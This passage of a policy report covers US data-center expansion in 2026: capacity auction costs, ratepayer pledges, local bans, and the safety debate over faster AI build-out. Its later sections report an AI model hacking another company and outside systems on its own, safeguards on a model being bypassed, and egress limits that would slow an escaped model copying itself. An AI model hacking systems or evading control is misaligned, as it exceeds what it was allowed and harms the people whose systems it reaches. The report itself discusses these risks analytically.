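A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would need about $2.60 of capacity a month at the first price and $29.25 at the last, if its supplier bought all its capacity at auction. Many suppliers own plants or have long contracts, so the $16.4 billion total of the July 2026 auction overstates what customers will pay, as PJM (2026) points out. Capacity is also only part of a bill. Average bills in New Jersey, which relies heavily on PJM's markets, rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025.

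Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total to data centers, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion in the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The monitor also estimates, according to Utility Dive, that the price cap PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, reduced costs by $13.1 billion over the first two auctions that used it. These prices partly reflect forecast demand. In November 2026, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until PJM removed data centers from its demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

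High prices are supposed to attract new power plants. In July, after three auctions at nine times the old price or more, PJM secured only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants, and it ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. Lahvis and colleagues blame permitting, siting, equipment shortages, uncertain market rules and the risk that forecast data centers are never built. The inclusion of permitting supports the administration's argument, but faster permits alone would not persuade investors to build plants that last for decades when the price is set for only one year.

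Shared grid upgrades also raise bills. When a utility builds lines and substations to connect a data center, it may spread the cost over all its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.3 billion of such costs in seven PJM states in 2024. If the data center closes early or never opens, the remaining customers have to pay off the equipment.

### When a large customer lowers rates

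A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else, because much of a utility's cost is fixed and the customer takes on a share of it. A utility with $1 billion in fixed costs that sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and needs $100 million of new equipment, the charge falls to about $92. If it needs $300 million of new equipment, the charge rises to about $108.

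Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to see lower average electricity prices after inflation. This is good evidence that data centers don't always raise rates. But many utilities had spare capacity in those years, and PJM now has a shortage. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the state's auditors found in 2024 that the industry was paying its full share of costs under existing rates. They still expected further growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, because new plants and lines cost more than old ones.

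### The emergency auction and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's states called on PJM to hold an emergency auction. Technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts with new power plants, so that the companies, rather than households, would carry the risk. The longer contracts would address the weakness of one-year prices. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) predicts that this intervention will lead to "the single largest development of power plants in U.S. history".

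PJM proposed its own version, a "backstop" auction, and had filed the plan with FERC by early August. PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The pledge applies to the whole country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*, signers promise to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need, and to pay the full cost of that energy and the infrastructure behind it. They also promise to make backup generators available in grid emergencies. Merino (2026) reported in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge to prevent data center costs hitting households* that the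 administration added nearly 200 signers on July 23, the first anniversary of the Action Plan.

Trump proclaimed the pledge to be national policy, but it is voluntary and has no binding enforcement mechanism, as Power Magazine noted. The pledge also deals better with grid upgrades than with auction prices. In the example above, the data center paid for all of its own capacity and its neighbors' costs still doubled. A company can prevent this by building a new plant, but the pledge's wording also allows it to buy power from an existing plant, which leaves less supply for everyone else.

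State regulators can make such promises binding, since they set retail rates. A rule that Ohio approved in July 2025 requires large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 still pays for 85. This protects other customers from paying for idle lines, but it doesn't address the regional capacity price.

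### Moratoria and ballot measures

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that paused new data centers for a year, the first statewide moratorium in the country. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced similar bills, but none had become law. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said developers worried more about the precedent than about New York. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China", which is close to the White House's argument.

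Local governments have gone further than the states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures are temporary pauses while officials write standards, but they still delay developers, and a company that builds in many places has to follow hundreds of local debates.

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and took the restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts them as follows:

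- **Approved, 27 measures that limit or oppose data centers.** They include five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.
- **Defeated, 13 measures that favored data centers.** Four would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio.
- **The exception.** Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

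Nine of the 40 were nonbinding. The places that voted are also a poor sample of the country. Measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. But the result was lopsided in several states, and voters had favored limits in all six local measures earlier in the year.

Poll results depend on the question asked. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October 2026 survey by Bowling Green State University. A temporary ban is milder than many of the November measures, so the figure does not show that 71 percent want to keep data centers out permanently. In 2025, the news outlet Heatmap asked Americans whether they would welcome a data center near them, and 44 percent said yes.

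### Why Washington cannot rezone a town

The permitting order directs federal agencies, but a president cannot direct a county zoning board, because states hold the general power to regulate land use and pass much of it on to local governments. Congress could limit that power by statute, as it did for cell towers in 1996, when it left zoning decisions with local governments but barred them from prohibiting wireless service outright. The main exception to local control is federal land, where local zoning generally does not bind the federal government.

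So the administration has to persuade communities. Trump has urged them to accept data centers for the jobs and tax revenue (St. George, 2026, *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*). Virginia's experience supports much of this case. State auditors estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and contributes $9.1 billion a year to its economy. In counties and cities with established data centers, the industry provides up to 31 percent of local revenue, which pays for schools and keeps other taxes down.

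But most of those jobs are in construction, and a typical data center employs only about 50 people once it is running. Virginia also gave up $928 million in sales tax in fiscal year 2023 to attract the industry. A town that hosts one project after another can keep construction workers busy for years, but a town with a single data center gets mainly tax revenue.

The tax revenue also goes to different people from those who bear the burdens. A county in Virginia collects property tax from its data centers, while households across PJM's 13 states help pay the higher capacity prices. The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, power a data center across the state line in Tennessee.

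## Does a faster build-out make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

Any industry that used as much electricity as AI would pollute the air and raise bills. Critics concerned with AI safety object to what the data centers are for. They accept the White House's premise that more compute produces more capable AI, and draw the opposite conclusion from it:

1. More compute lets developers build more capable systems sooner.
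2. Methods for controlling those systems are improving more slowly than the systems themselves.
3. A government that treats AI as a race rewards speed, so caution becomes expensive.
4. Removing limits on construction therefore raises the risk that someone builds a system nobody can control.

The White House concedes part of this. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable ones, "are poorly understood". Events since then support the critics. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company on its own, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). A New York Times investigation reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns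 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). That looks like haste, but competition between companies could explain it just as well as a national race could.

When the plan came out, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) predicted that the American plan and a rival Chinese one would "intensify the race between the two nations". In the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the administration's approach "puts corporate profits ahead of public safety". Branch was criticizing the whole policy, including its effects on communities, rather than the risk of losing control of AI.

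The critics' argument that faster permitting makes AI more dangerous is weak. The longest waits are for grid connections and equipment, so the permitting measures may barely speed up construction. If so, they add little risk. Developers also use compute to serve customers and test their models for safety, so not all the extra capacity goes into building more powerful systems. The critics have a better case against treating AI as a race, because doing so affects how willing the government is to regulate.

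### Is an American lead safer?

Supporters of the build-out reply that someone will develop advanced AI anyway, and that an American lead is better than a Chinese one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that losing the country's edge would threaten national security (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

The reply is persuasive if the main danger is an authoritarian government using AI for weapons or repression, but the developer's nationality offers much less protection against a system that escapes human control. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI, urged both countries to slow down together. In a television interview quoted by Superville and Tang, Coxon said that otherwise "we risk running the same race with China".

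A wide lead could also allow time for safety work. A country 12 months ahead could spend six months on it and still be six months ahead. The United States had a chance to try this in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump treated the lead as something to protect rather than use, answering that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way".

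David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped write the plan, told AI companies to slow down voluntarily, writing that they could simply "agree not to build it" if they did not want superintelligence. But even with a national lead over China, a company such as Anthropic would lose ground to OpenAI or Google if it paused alone. The companies therefore probably need a common rule before any of them can use the time the lead gives them.

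America's lead may also be short. Alejandra Caraballo of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a first-mover advantage might last only "a year or two". In the plan, the White House describes the risks in American models as a likely preview of what adversaries will soon have. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that slowing American companies would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less worth stealing, and they would have weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. How much this would slow them depends on how much they rely on American work.

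The government has used some of America's lead in AI to proceed more cautiously. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards, the Wilson Center reports. By December, the administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These checks affect who can use a finished model but don't stop companies from building more powerful ones.

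### Does building at home give the government more control?

American officials can inspect a data center in Virginia, and American courts can enforce rules there. They may be unable to do so abroad. This is a good reason to build data centers in the United States, but building them there makes AI safer only if the government uses these powers.

The plan attaches no AI safety condition to the support it offers builders. Its main security condition is that builders keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure. A developer with no safety program could qualify under the permitting order.

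The government could attach AI safety conditions to the use of federal land and money, as Biden attached conditions on clean power and labor standards. A lease at Savannah River, for example, could require the tenant to let the government test new models before release. Congress could also regulate AI developers directly, wherever they rent computers.

### What the plan recommends on safety

The White House included safety research and security measures in the plan and gave much of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The results below come from the Wilson Center's review, which covers the period up to August 27, 2026.

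| Subject | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | A research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon to test AI systems | None reported |
| Model evaluations | CAISI tests frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Evaluations of three Chinese models |
| High-security data centers | New technical standards for military and intelligence sites | An initial draft of NIST SP 800-239, and a presidential order for a roadmap |
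| Incident response | Agencies add AI to their plans for handling failures and cyberattacks | None reported |

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, and control research looks for ways to limit what the model can do. The White House wanted progress on both partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. Agencies may have worked on these subjects, or on incident response, without publishing their work.

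CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. These studies help officials judge how far behind China is, but the critics' argument is mainly about the more powerful American models. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results.

SP 800-239, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analyzes threats and security gaps in AI data centers and offers basic recommendations. NIST guidance normally binds private companies only when a law or contract requires them to follow it. The document is still a draft, and companies that build now may have to add protections later.

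All four recommendations assign work to federal agencies, but none requires construction to wait for the results, so developers can keep adding compute even if the research on control fails.

### Why the theft of a model is a safety problem

Training a model sets billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Anyone who steals the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor the stolen copy or turn it off.

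A model trained in a data center can be copied onto a portable drive. One trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights.

Theft would also undo the argument about buying time. If China is 12 months behind and steals the leading model, it closes most of the gap in a day, however many data centers the United States has built.

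One defense is to limit how fast data can leave a data center. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit would make it harder for a model that had escaped its developer's control to copy itself elsewhere. The plan's standards for high-security data centers could therefore improve safety a lot, but the White House proposed them for military and intelligence use, while companies train their leading models in commercial data centers.

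### Trump's position on guardrails

On September 13, 2026, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters, before blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He also said "whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang reported.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others. Trump repeated his support for rapid data center construction the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu reported that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

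Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits. In its letter, the coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The reported warnings inside OpenAI support that view, because executives were free to ignore them.

The administration has since become more involved. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). By early December the administration had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

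### Proposals to slow AI down

Large data centers are easier to find and count than new ideas in software, so restricting them is an appealing way to slow AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on new data centers, to give democracy "a chance to catch up" with what he called an "unregulated sprint".

The main objection to a pause is that companies would build abroad instead, where the United States has less control. Existing data centers would also keep running, and developers would learn to use them better. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with the same chips could do about 2.8 times as much after a year (2^(12/8)). Without the pause, if its computing capacity had also doubled, it could have done about 5.7 times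 as much. So the pause would slow progress considerably without stopping it. A long pause might have a larger effect, because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups filed a lawsuit aimed at AI models rather than the buildings. They asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They argue in the complaint, which Swenson quotes, that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

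A business-practices case is an awkward way to set national AI policy. Even if the groups win, the order would bind only five companies, and developers in China and elsewhere could continue. The five companies could also keep running their existing models, so they would still need data centers.

The SAFE AI Act would give the decision to the federal government. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in the announcement (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

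Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to developing them, which could presumably include compute. Unlike a construction pause, such limits would let the government restrain the training of frontier models while hospitals and other users still got new data centers.

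Hashim and colleagues consider the draft bill the strongest of three serious bills in Congress, but they object to its timing. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, better methods alone would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance almost fivefold in those 18 months. Opponents who share Trump's view of the race object that limits on American companies would help China catch up. The draft has only one Republican sponsor so far.
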